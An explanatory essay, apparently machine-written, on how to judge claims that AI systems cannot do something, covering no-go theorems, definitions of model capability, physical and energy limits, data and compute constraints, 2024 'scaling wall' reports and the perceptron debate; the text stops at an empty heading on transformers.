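# Claims about what AI systems cannot do, and how to judge them

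## What it means to say that an AI system cannot do something

An impossibility claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that no system of a stated kind can do a stated thing. Such claims are as old as the field. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that machines cannot match human mathematicians, that programs trained on text cannot understand it or stop making things up, that learning from data cannot lead to human-level ability, and that nobody can verify an advanced system to be safe. Some of these arguments rest on theorems, some on physics, and some on a long run of failures. Impossibility claims matter because a government will not prepare for a capability it thinks is impossible, and a company may stop trying to fix a flaw it thinks is permanent.

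"Cannot" is ambiguous. The claim that AI cannot diagnose rare diseases may mean that no existing system does it, that nobody knows how to build one that would, or that no AI system ever could. The first claim can become outdated with the next release, and the second holds only until somebody finds a method. Only the third is a claim of impossibility, and it needs a different kind of support because a survey of today's systems doesn't cover those that have yet to be built.

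### Objective and epistemic possibility

Philosophers distinguish objective possibility from epistemic possibility. Something is objectively possible if the world allows it, whatever anyone knows. It is epistemically possible if present knowledge does not rule it out. If nobody has proved or refuted a mathematical conjecture, its truth and its falsity are both epistemically possible. Only one of them is objectively possible, because a true mathematical statement could not have been false.

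"We know of no way to do it" describes the state of knowledge, and people go wrong when they take it to mean that no way exists. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat "For all we know, a machine could do this" as a finding that machines have the potential, when the speaker may only be admitting ignorance.

Objective possibility comes in several kinds, and Williamson, in *Modal Science*, counts physical possibility and immediate practical possibility among them. These kinds differ in which laws, rules, designs or resources are held fixed, meaning that an argument does not allow them to vary. A crewed flight to Mars is physically possible because it is possible when only the laws of nature are held fixed, but it is not practically possible this afternoon, given the rockets now on launch pads. Claims about what AI cannot do vary at least as widely. A task might be beyond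 the model that runs on a phone, the largest model now in existence, every network of a certain design, every digital computer, or any physical object at all. Evidence for one of these claims may be no evidence for the next.

### Two routes to a verdict

Observation and experiment are one of the two main ways scientists learn what is possible. An actual instance of something, called an existence proof, shows that it is possible. In 1828 the chemist Friedrich Wöhler reported that he had made urea, a compound that animals produce, in his laboratory. This was evidence against the doctrine that only living things could make such substances. Critics doubted whether his starting materials were free of anything from a living source, and it took further work, such as Hermann Kolbe's production of acetic acid in 1845, to persuade them. An existence proof therefore depends on evidence that the thing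 done was the thing in question. The same doubt arises when a program passes a test whose answers may have been in its training data.

People can learn that something is possible without observing that exact case. Wirling (2022), in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, describes an account by the philosopher Sónia Roca-Royes in which people learn what is possible for one thing from what has happened to others that are similar in relevant ways. A buyer may conclude that a young horse can jump a 1.3-metre fence because other horses of its breed and size regularly do. Which similarities are relevant depends on the question. A mare may resemble a stallion in most respects, but her ability to give birth is not evidence that he can. If there is no similar case, as with a 2.55-metre fence, the buyer should hold no view either way. Wirling proposes that scientists often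 fill such gaps by building models. Epidemiologists cannot release a virus into a town, but they can release it into a simulated one, and if the simulation resembles the town in the relevant respects, the result is evidence of what could happen in the real town.

Impossibility is harder to establish by observation, because people can observe only that attempts fail. If many varied attempts by competent, well-motivated people all fail, the best explanation may be that the thing cannot be done. This inference can be wrong, and it depends more on the variety of the attempts than on their number. For example, if a hundred people fail to break a plate by squeezing it, their failures tell us little about whether it would break if dropped.

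The other way to show that something cannot happen is to start from a theory, a model or a set of rules, suppose that the thing happens, and derive a contradiction. In chess, nobody can open the game by moving the queen, because its own side's pieces block every direction it could move and the rules do not let it jump. This conclusion is certain, but it depends on holding both the rules and the starting position fixed. Under the rules alone, a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The rules define chess, so a player who changed them would be playing a different game. In nature and engineering, no rule book settles what to hold fixed, so the person making the argument has to choose and may choose wrongly.

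For decades, crystallographers believed that no material could scatter a beam of electrons into a pattern of sharp spots with certain symmetries. They understood a crystal as an array of atoms that repeats regularly in space, and geometry rules out those symmetries for such an array. They also knew that crystals produce sharp spots, and they assumed that only a repeating array could do so. In 1982 Dan Shechtman found a metal alloy that produced sharp spots with one of the forbidden symmetries. He and three colleagues published the result in 1984, and materials of this sort became known as quasicrystals. It is still true that no repeating array has that symmetry. The reasoning was valid, but it relied on the false premise that sharp spots require repetition, and it took an actual example to expose the error.

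Scientists use the two routes together. Experiments suggest what a theory should hold fixed, and experimenters then use the theory to decide which attempts are worth making. If a theory implies that something is impossible, one clear counterexample shows that some part of the theory is wrong.

### What a no-go result contains

Physicists have a name for proofs of the second kind. A no-go result is a proof that a goal contradicts a set of assumptions. In 1932 John von Neumann published one against hidden variables in quantum mechanics, that is, against further facts about a particle that would settle in advance the outcomes to which the theory gives only probabilities. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that he had assumed, without justification, something equivalent to his conclusion. Physicists unaware of her criticism still called the proof decisive in 1963, and only after John Bell's analysis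 of 1966 did opinion turn. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, recounts this history and asks what such a proof can establish. He takes it apart into five elements:

- the goal (G), which is the thing that the proof seems to forbid;
- the physical assumptions (P), such as that energy is conserved;
- the mathematical structure (M) that represents those assumptions;
- the framework (F) in which the derivation takes place, which may be pure mathematics, a particular theory or a model;
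- the background assumptions (B), well-supported beliefs that play no part in the derivation but that the goal would upset.

P, expressed in M and within F, leads to a result that conflicts with G or B. At least one of these elements must then be dropped, but the proof doesn't show which. Dardashti writes this as ¬G ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬M, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". He intends the formula more as a list of directions for research than as strict logic, because changing one element usually means changing others.

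His main example comes from particle physics. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. Some symmetries concern space and time, such as moving an experiment to another place. Others are internal and exchange one kind of particle for another, such as swapping protons and neutrons in the description of the strong nuclear force. In the 1960s physicists hoped to combine the two kinds into one larger symmetry, both to explain why the proton and the neutron differ slightly in mass and to group particles with different spins into single families. Their attempts failed, and a series of no-go results followed. The last, which Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published in 1967, showed that under five stated conditions the two kinds of symmetry can coexist but cannot mix. Most of the field considered the question settled.

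Within seven years of Coleman and Mandula's theorem, three separate groups had combined the symmetries that it ruled out combining. None of them was trying to refute the theorem, and their first papers did not mention it. Without quite realising it, they had described symmetries with a more general kind of algebra than physicists normally used, one that mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s. Everyone had taken the usual algebra for granted, and it was not among the theorem's five conditions. The result was supersymmetry, a family of theories in which the forbidden combination exists. The combination had always been possible in a consistent theory, whether or not it occurs in nature.

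Dardashti concludes that a no-go result is at first best read as a "go" result, one that shows where a way around it might be found. He observes that researchers tend to give up the goal because it is the only element not yet established, while the others look like settled science. He thinks the mathematics deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, since experiments test it only indirectly and nobody can list all the structures that might replace it. The case for impossibility can still grow stronger as people try alternatives. If each replacement for an assumption leads to a new no-go result, or to physical consequences that nobody can accept, the original assumption gains support and the goal looks less achievable. Dardashti gives other examples of theorems that physicists got around, including a 1981 proof that neutrinos could not be simulated on a grid of points, which later researchers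 avoided by adding a dimension to the grid. He chose these cases to illustrate his point, so they can't be used to estimate how often no-go results are overcome.

An impossibility result can also stop being relevant when the goal changes. In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro (2016) argues that some theorems about quantum mechanics count against certain theories of how the world works, but do not apply to the question of which physical systems people could build to reproduce quantum statistics by classical means. Much of the dispute over AI has the same form. The mathematics is often beyond question, but the engineer's goal is more modest than the one the theorem forbids.

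### Algorithms, hard problems and the direction of an idealization

Many arguments about AI use theorems from the theory of computation. An algorithm is a series of exact steps that a machine can follow without judgement. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but every algorithm for it needs time or memory that grows too fast with the size of the input to be practical. For example, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of size n needs about a thousand steps when n is 10 and more than 10³⁰ when n is 100. Proofs of intractability often rely on a further assumption, such as that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find, and their conclusions hold only if that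 assumption is true.

Results of both sorts are usually worst-case results, which concern the hardest inputs a problem allows and may be a poor guide to typical ones. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is a textbook hard problem, yet programs routinely find the shortest trip through thousands of real places. How much a worst-case result matters in practice depends on the distribution of inputs, meaning how likely each input is, and the inputs people care about may seldom include the hard ones.

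Impossibility theorems about AI describe idealized machines, which deliberately depart from real ones. *Modeling the Possible*, by Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, reports the conventional view that idealizations distort features of a real system, whereas abstractions leave features out. Only some distortions undermine an impossibility claim, so it isn't enough to object that real computers are nothing like the machine in the proof.

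If an idealized system cannot do a task, the real system cannot do it either, provided that the idealized system can do everything the real one can and the idealization has not made the task harder. For example, a machine that fails at a task with unlimited memory would also fail with less. But the result may not apply to real systems if the unlimited memory is given to a program that the machine has to analyse, because this makes the program harder to predict, and the task may become harder than any that arises in reality.

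A proof that no system can succeed on every input rules out more than most users need. A system could still succeed on all the inputs it will ever meet, or on all but one in a billion. A proof about a model without a calculator, written notes or a second attempt may also not apply to real systems that have these things. Other simplifications, such as assuming that errors are independent, could make a task look either harder or easier than it is, and only examining the real errors can settle which. A proof that something is possible carries over to a real system only if the idealized system had no advantage that the real one lacks.

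### What "can" means for a trained model

Most of the current claims concern language models, neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and training adjusts them. The function does not handle text directly. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the list of tokens so far and returns a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

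pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature, and a low value concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores. A sampling procedure picks a token and adds it to the list, and then the process starts again.

It is therefore unclear at first what "it" refers to in "it cannot do this". Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the core function alone. They treat the tokenizer, the sampling procedure, the wording of the prompt and any attached tools as background conditions, like the lighting during an eye test. They admit that this is largely a convention and allow that elaborate additions may amount to a new model. The choice matters in practice because a proof about the bare function may not hold for the same function with a search engine and a program that checks its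 answers.

Harding and Sharadin then ask what it takes for a model to be able to do something, using an imaginary expert, Kevin, who tells Ming vases from forgeries. A single answer proves little, because a right one may be luck and a wrong one may be due to bad light. Even a long run of right answers can mislead if he had memorised those vases, or was sorting them by wear and the forgeries happened to be the worn ones. The same problems arise with machines. A program that picks tokens at random will eventually produce any correct answer. Changes in prompting, such as adding worked examples or asking for intermediate steps, raise scores on many tasks without changing the model. The language model BERT did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using crude rules, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. Its performance dropped on examples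 that researchers built so that these rules would give the wrong answer.

One proposal is that a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Here "tries" means only that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. One can test for this by changing the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would get the original sum right but fail this test.

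The account has difficulties, some of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. Its behavioural test cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, as real understanding and a perfect imitation of it might. Also, if a model were trained so thoroughly against writing hate speech that no prompt could make it write any, it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest an amendment requiring that the model have a real probability of doing what leads to success.

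Under this definition, it is harder to show that a model cannot do something than to show that it can. One set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds is enough to show ability, but showing inability means ruling out every such set, and the possible prompts alone are too many to try. A failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of inability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model can fail a single test item because the wording is ambiguous or the answer was extracted incorrectly, in which case the failure reveals nothing about the model's capability. This is a serious problem for safety testing, where testers often hope to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given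 harmful capability.

Ability also comes in degrees. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines it by the probability that a model solves a task within a fixed budget of computation. Tasks with a probability close to zero are effectively impossible for the model with its present parameters, those above a chosen threshold are reliably solvable, and those in between are uncertain. The budget matters because more attempts raise the chance of success. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a hundred attempts with a one per cent chance each give a 63 per cent chance overall. Where correct answers are easy to recognise, a system that runs the model many times and checks each answer can therefore usually solve a task that the model nearly always fails on a single attempt.

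Published studies often test particular models but state their conclusions about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined more than 18,000 papers that evaluate language models, and estimates that about 52 per cent of the abstracts do this. The typical paper used a model well behind the best then available, and the gap has been growing. Among full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21 per cent disclosed whether it was switched on. A doctor or a legislator can therefore be told that AI fails at diagnosis when the study found only that one cheap model failed with no tools and a bare prompt. *Frontier Lag* did not rerun the studies, so it does not show how many of the failures would disappear with a better model.

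### Four questions for every case

An argument that AI cannot do something has to answer four questions before anyone can tell how far it reaches.

1. What exactly does it rule out? A proof against perfect performance leaves very good performance untouched, and a proof about one network design, such as the early networks called perceptrons, leaves other designs alone.
2. What does it hold fixed? The answer may be the laws of physics, a type of training, a budget, or something that nobody thought to write down, as with the algebra behind the Coleman-Mandula theorem.
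3. Do real systems meet its assumptions? Where they do not, the direction of the departure decides whether the conclusion survives.
4. What have people observed since? One genuine success refutes the claim that success is impossible. Continued failure supports the claim to the extent that people have tried hard and in different ways.

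## Ceilings drawn from physical law, energy and data

The impossibility claims that are hardest to overturn assume only the laws of physics. If thermodynamics or quantum mechanics rules out a computation, no new design or larger budget will make it possible, unless the physics is wrong. Computers face such limits, but anyone who cites them as limits on AI has to show that useful machines would come near them.

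### Heat, speed and memory

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Its entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, removes that entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. If their absolute temperature is T, the heat per erased bit is at least

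E = kT ln 2

Landauer's bound, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested it by using a laser to hold a microscopic glass bead in one of two positions, which represented a bit. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the average heat released came to the bound.

The bound assumes surroundings at a steady temperature and a bit whose value is unknown. The bound is lower for a colder computer, but on Earth refrigeration uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. The bound also applies only when a computer erases information. Ordinary chips do this constantly. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and gives out one, so its output usually does not reveal its inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any computation without erasing, which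 means Landauer's bound does not limit computation itself. The computer keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs the steps backwards to clear the record. This reversible computing needs extra memory and time, and correcting random errors still means erasing bits, so nobody has yet built a practical machine that makes much use of it.

Nvidia's B200, a chip that many data centres use for AI, uses far more energy than the physical minimum. It draws about 1,000 watts and can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 150 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This ratio overstates the gap, because each operation passes through many gates. But even if each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take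 about 12 gigawatt-hours on B200s at full speed, roughly the electricity that 1,200 American homes use in a year. At the thousand-bit minimum, it would take 80 kilowatt-hours, about what the battery of a large electric car holds.

Engineers may still be unable to close the gap. Wires lose energy, transistors leak, and a signal close to the thermal minimum is hard to tell from noise. Chips may stop improving long before they reach Landauer's bound, but an argument that they will has to be based on chip engineering rather than on the bound itself.

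Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated physical limits on a computer's speed and memory in 2000. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, and this time shrinks as the system's energy grows. A system with energy E can make at most 2E/πħ such changes per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram "laptop" that devotes all its mass-energy to computing, and got about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. If the laptop filled one litre, its entropy would limit its memory to about 10³¹ bits. It would be a ball of plasma and radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. Nobody expects to build it, but the limit also applies to real computers, because the calculation assumes the most favourable conditions.

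### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics allow an object of that size, at body temperature and on that power, to do everything human minds do. Any argument that human-level intelligence needs more energy or matter than the universe can supply is therefore wrong.

How much the brain shows about machines depends on which similarities are relevant, as in Roca-Royes's account of how people learn what is possible from similar cases. For heat and energy, the relevant similarity is clear because a brain and a chip obey the same thermodynamics. It is less clear for computation. Someone who thinks the brain uses physics that no digital computer can reproduce may accept everything in the last paragraph and still deny that a computer could match the brain. The brain's existence also doesn't show whether people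 can find out how to build its equal, and it sets no upper limit on intelligence.

Estimates of how much computing a machine would need to match the brain are rough. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. A single B200 exceeds that rate but draws about fifty times as much power as the brain. A 10²⁶-operation training run uses thousands of times more energy than the roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours a brain uses in its first twenty years. These two energy figures aren't quite comparable, because a child starts from a design that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and a developer can copy a finished model as often as it likes.

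### Deutsch's principle

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch defends a much more general claim, that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. If nobody could ever bring about some physical change, however much they knew, that would be a testable regularity in nature that needed an explanation. Deutsch takes such a regularity to be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the laws of nature would forbid the change.

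One objection is that some regularities are accidents. Philosophers of science often illustrate this by comparing a mile-wide sphere of uranium with a gold sphere of the same size. Physics forbids the uranium sphere, which would explode before it was complete. It allows the gold sphere, but one may never exist for lack of gold. Deutsch could answer that people with enough knowledge would make gold from other elements. That answer works for gold but not for everything, because the matter and energy within reach are finite and depend on how the universe began as well as on its laws. Deutsch could say that those starting conditions can forbid things too, but then "forbidden by the laws of nature" would mean little more than "impossible".

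The other difficulty is in the phrase "given the right knowledge". The principle doesn't guarantee that anybody will find the knowledge, find it within a century, or have the resources to use it. Deutsch, for example, thinks machines with general intelligence must be possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process (the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle). But in 2012 he wrote that the effort to build them had made no progress in six decades.

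The principle is still a useful test of impossibility claims. Under it, anyone who says that AI can never do something has to name the law that forbids it. Many people who predict a limit mean that some resource will run out first, not that a law stands in the way.

### Running out of text

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is limited. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the forecast, estimating the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and predicting that models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet.

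These forecasts assumed that models would keep training on public text written by humans and that training sets would keep growing. They did not predict that AI progress would stop, and Villalobos and colleagues named ways around the shortage, including training on text generated by models (synthetic data). The shift between the two forecasts shows how much the date depended on which data counted as usable. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found that a model could train on the same text about four times and benefit almost as much as from fresh text.

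The larger change came from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model produces its own training material, so the scarce input becomes good problems with reliable scoring. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the developer Anthropic now runs thousands of such training environments. Better selection of text has also mattered. The forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that improvements in data are far larger than most of the recent improvements in network design, and that even the new uses of reinforcement learning depend on their datasets.

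The shortage still deserves to be taken seriously. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare kinds of content and eventually produce nonsense. Other researchers found that this need not happen if the synthetic text adds to the human text instead of replacing it. Reinforcement learning is also easiest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but much of what people want from AI can't be checked this way. Leading developers no longer publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the public stock is left.

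### The reports of a wall

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains than their developers had hoped. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, reportedly improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Commentators concluded that scaling had hit a wall.

Scaling here means making a model better by training it with more computation, or "compute". Developers track the result with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text before any reinforcement learning. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss L falls with compute C roughly as

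L ∝ C^(−0.05)

so that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Diminishing returns had been part of the picture from the start. The claim of a wall had to mean something stronger, either that loss had stopped following the curve or that lower loss had stopped making models more useful.

Developers kept their loss figures secret until November 2026, when OpenAI published its own. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's two weeks later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. The table shows some of the loss figures reported by 机器之心 beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests. The two companies measured loss on different text, so loss figures can be compared only between models from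 the same company. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
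| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The 2024 reports that AI progress had hit a wall had a real basis. Anthropic's loss did not change between June 2024 and February 2025, and Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, had a better loss than o3 but was the weaker model. However, the reports covered only pretraining, and reinforcement learning was already raising capability without improvements at that stage. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, seven months before the first of those reports. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

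Pretraining then recovered as well, so the plateau of 2024 was a limit of the methods used at the time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Growth in capability scores did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

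### Compute and electricity

Forecasts of a power shortage usually assume that better models will need ever larger training runs. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. Shortages have already affected some companies. Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre because the grid could not supply enough power in time. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company risked having chips it could not plug in.

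The largest training runs have proved less necessary than forecasts assumed. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same performance from less compute. Radar Digital reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 13,000 B200 chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed. The chips would draw about 13 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Companies are planning sites a hundred times that size.

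"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models may well have used more. Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, at 2023 compute levels, to two innovations whose benefit grows with scale. These were replacing an older network design with the transformer and better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. A developer whose compute stopped growing would have gained much less from either.

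Researchers also need compute to test ideas for better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and 机器之心 lists experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning among its uses. This raises the question of whether research is running into a limit too.

The closest outside look at that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain it, according to the summary by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes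 other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Efficiency gains need both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra's final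 guess is about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find.

Karthik Tadepalli thinks that this kind of reasoning gives AI too much of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With research compute held fixed, ten times the labour gives only about 3.5 times the progress. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to buy them more compute. When Tadepalli accounts for this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The formula may overstate what labour contributes, because under it extra researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. In practice, ideas are of little use until they are tested, which takes compute. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow AI progress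 even when no single training run needs an unusual amount of either, and governments could deliberately slow it by restricting research compute.

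## Theorems about one network design: perceptrons and transformers

Physical limits apply to every computer, but most theorems about neural networks apply to one design. At least twice, people have read such a theorem as a limit on a whole approach to AI. This happened in 1969 with the perceptron, an early neural network, and more recently with the transformer, the design behind most language models. Both times the mathematics was correct, but researchers got past the limit by changing something the theorem held fixed.

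### Exclusive-or and the perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by an adjustable number called a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. With two inputs it outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

Rosenblatt had a rule for adjusting a perceptron's weights after each mistake, and he and his colleagues proved that the rule always finds weights that do the task, if any exist. Newspapers reported that perceptrons would soon see, play chess better than people and reproduce.

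For some tasks no such weights exist. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron that computed it would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ;
- inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ;
- inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ;
- inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the last inequality, so no amount of training can find weights and a threshold that satisfy all the inequalities.

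A network with a second layer can compute exclusive-or. In the first layer, one unit computes OR (at least one input is 1) and another computes AND (both are 1). A final unit then computes exclusive-or by giving OR a weight of 1 and AND a weight of −1, with a threshold of ½. This was already known in 1969. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in the 1940s how much networks of such units could compute.

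*Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied a more powerful machine than the one above. Its input is a grid of black and white pixels. Each unit in a first layer can compute any yes-or-no function of the pixels connected to it, and one output unit takes a weighted sum of the results. Minsky and Papert called the largest number of pixels that any unit needs the order of the perceptron. A machine with a low order is simple and fast, because each unit uses only a few pixels and all the units work in parallel. They asked how high the order has to be for various tasks.

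One task was parity, which asks whether the number of black pixels is odd. Exclusive-or is parity for two pixels. Minsky and Papert proved that parity on n pixels needs order n, so at least one unit must connect to the whole grid. Parity depends only on how many pixels are black, so they could average the weights over every rearrangement of the pixels. The weighted sum then becomes a polynomial in the number of black pixels, with a degree no higher than the order. To give the right answers, the polynomial must cross the threshold each time that number rises by one. Crossing n times requires a degree, and therefore an order, of at least n. They also showed that connectedness, or whether the black pixels form a single figure, needs an order that grows without limit as the grid grows.

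The book gave an opinion, not a proof, about networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert called it an important research problem to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". In a 1971 report aimed at funding agencies, they admitted that almost nothing was known about one kind of multilayer machine, but said they believed it "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". Readers who thought Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks useless mistook this judgment for a theorem.

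### Backpropagation and the blame for the decline

The obstacle to multilayer networks was training them. Rosenblatt's rule works for a single layer of weights, but when a network with a hidden layer makes a mistake, the rule gives no way to work out which hidden units were responsible.

Backpropagation solves this by replacing the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight causes a small change in the output. The chain rule of calculus then gives each weight's effect on the error, layer by layer from the output backwards. Gradient descent uses this to move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became widely known only in 1986, through David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Their networks learned exclusive-or and parity from examples, and they wrote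 that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer learning was misplaced.

In the expanded 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969, and predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up. This prediction was another judgment, and it was wrong. Developers now use gradient descent and backpropagation to train language models with hundreds of billions of weights.

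Many histories blame *Perceptrons* for the decline of neural network research in the 1970s. The book probably contributed, since Minsky and Papert were prominent and many people thought its results were broader than they were. One reviewer, H. D. Block, complained at the time that it covered "a severely limited class of machines". But the field had other problems. Minsky and Papert later said that research had stalled because nobody could find a better learning rule than Rosenblatt's, and the long wait for backpropagation supports them. Neural network researchers were also competing for money and scarce computing time with symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the "official" reading of the dispute, that neural networks had to be abandoned, took hold because it helped to legitimise symbolic AI as that field established itself.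 Researchers rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

### One pass through a transformer

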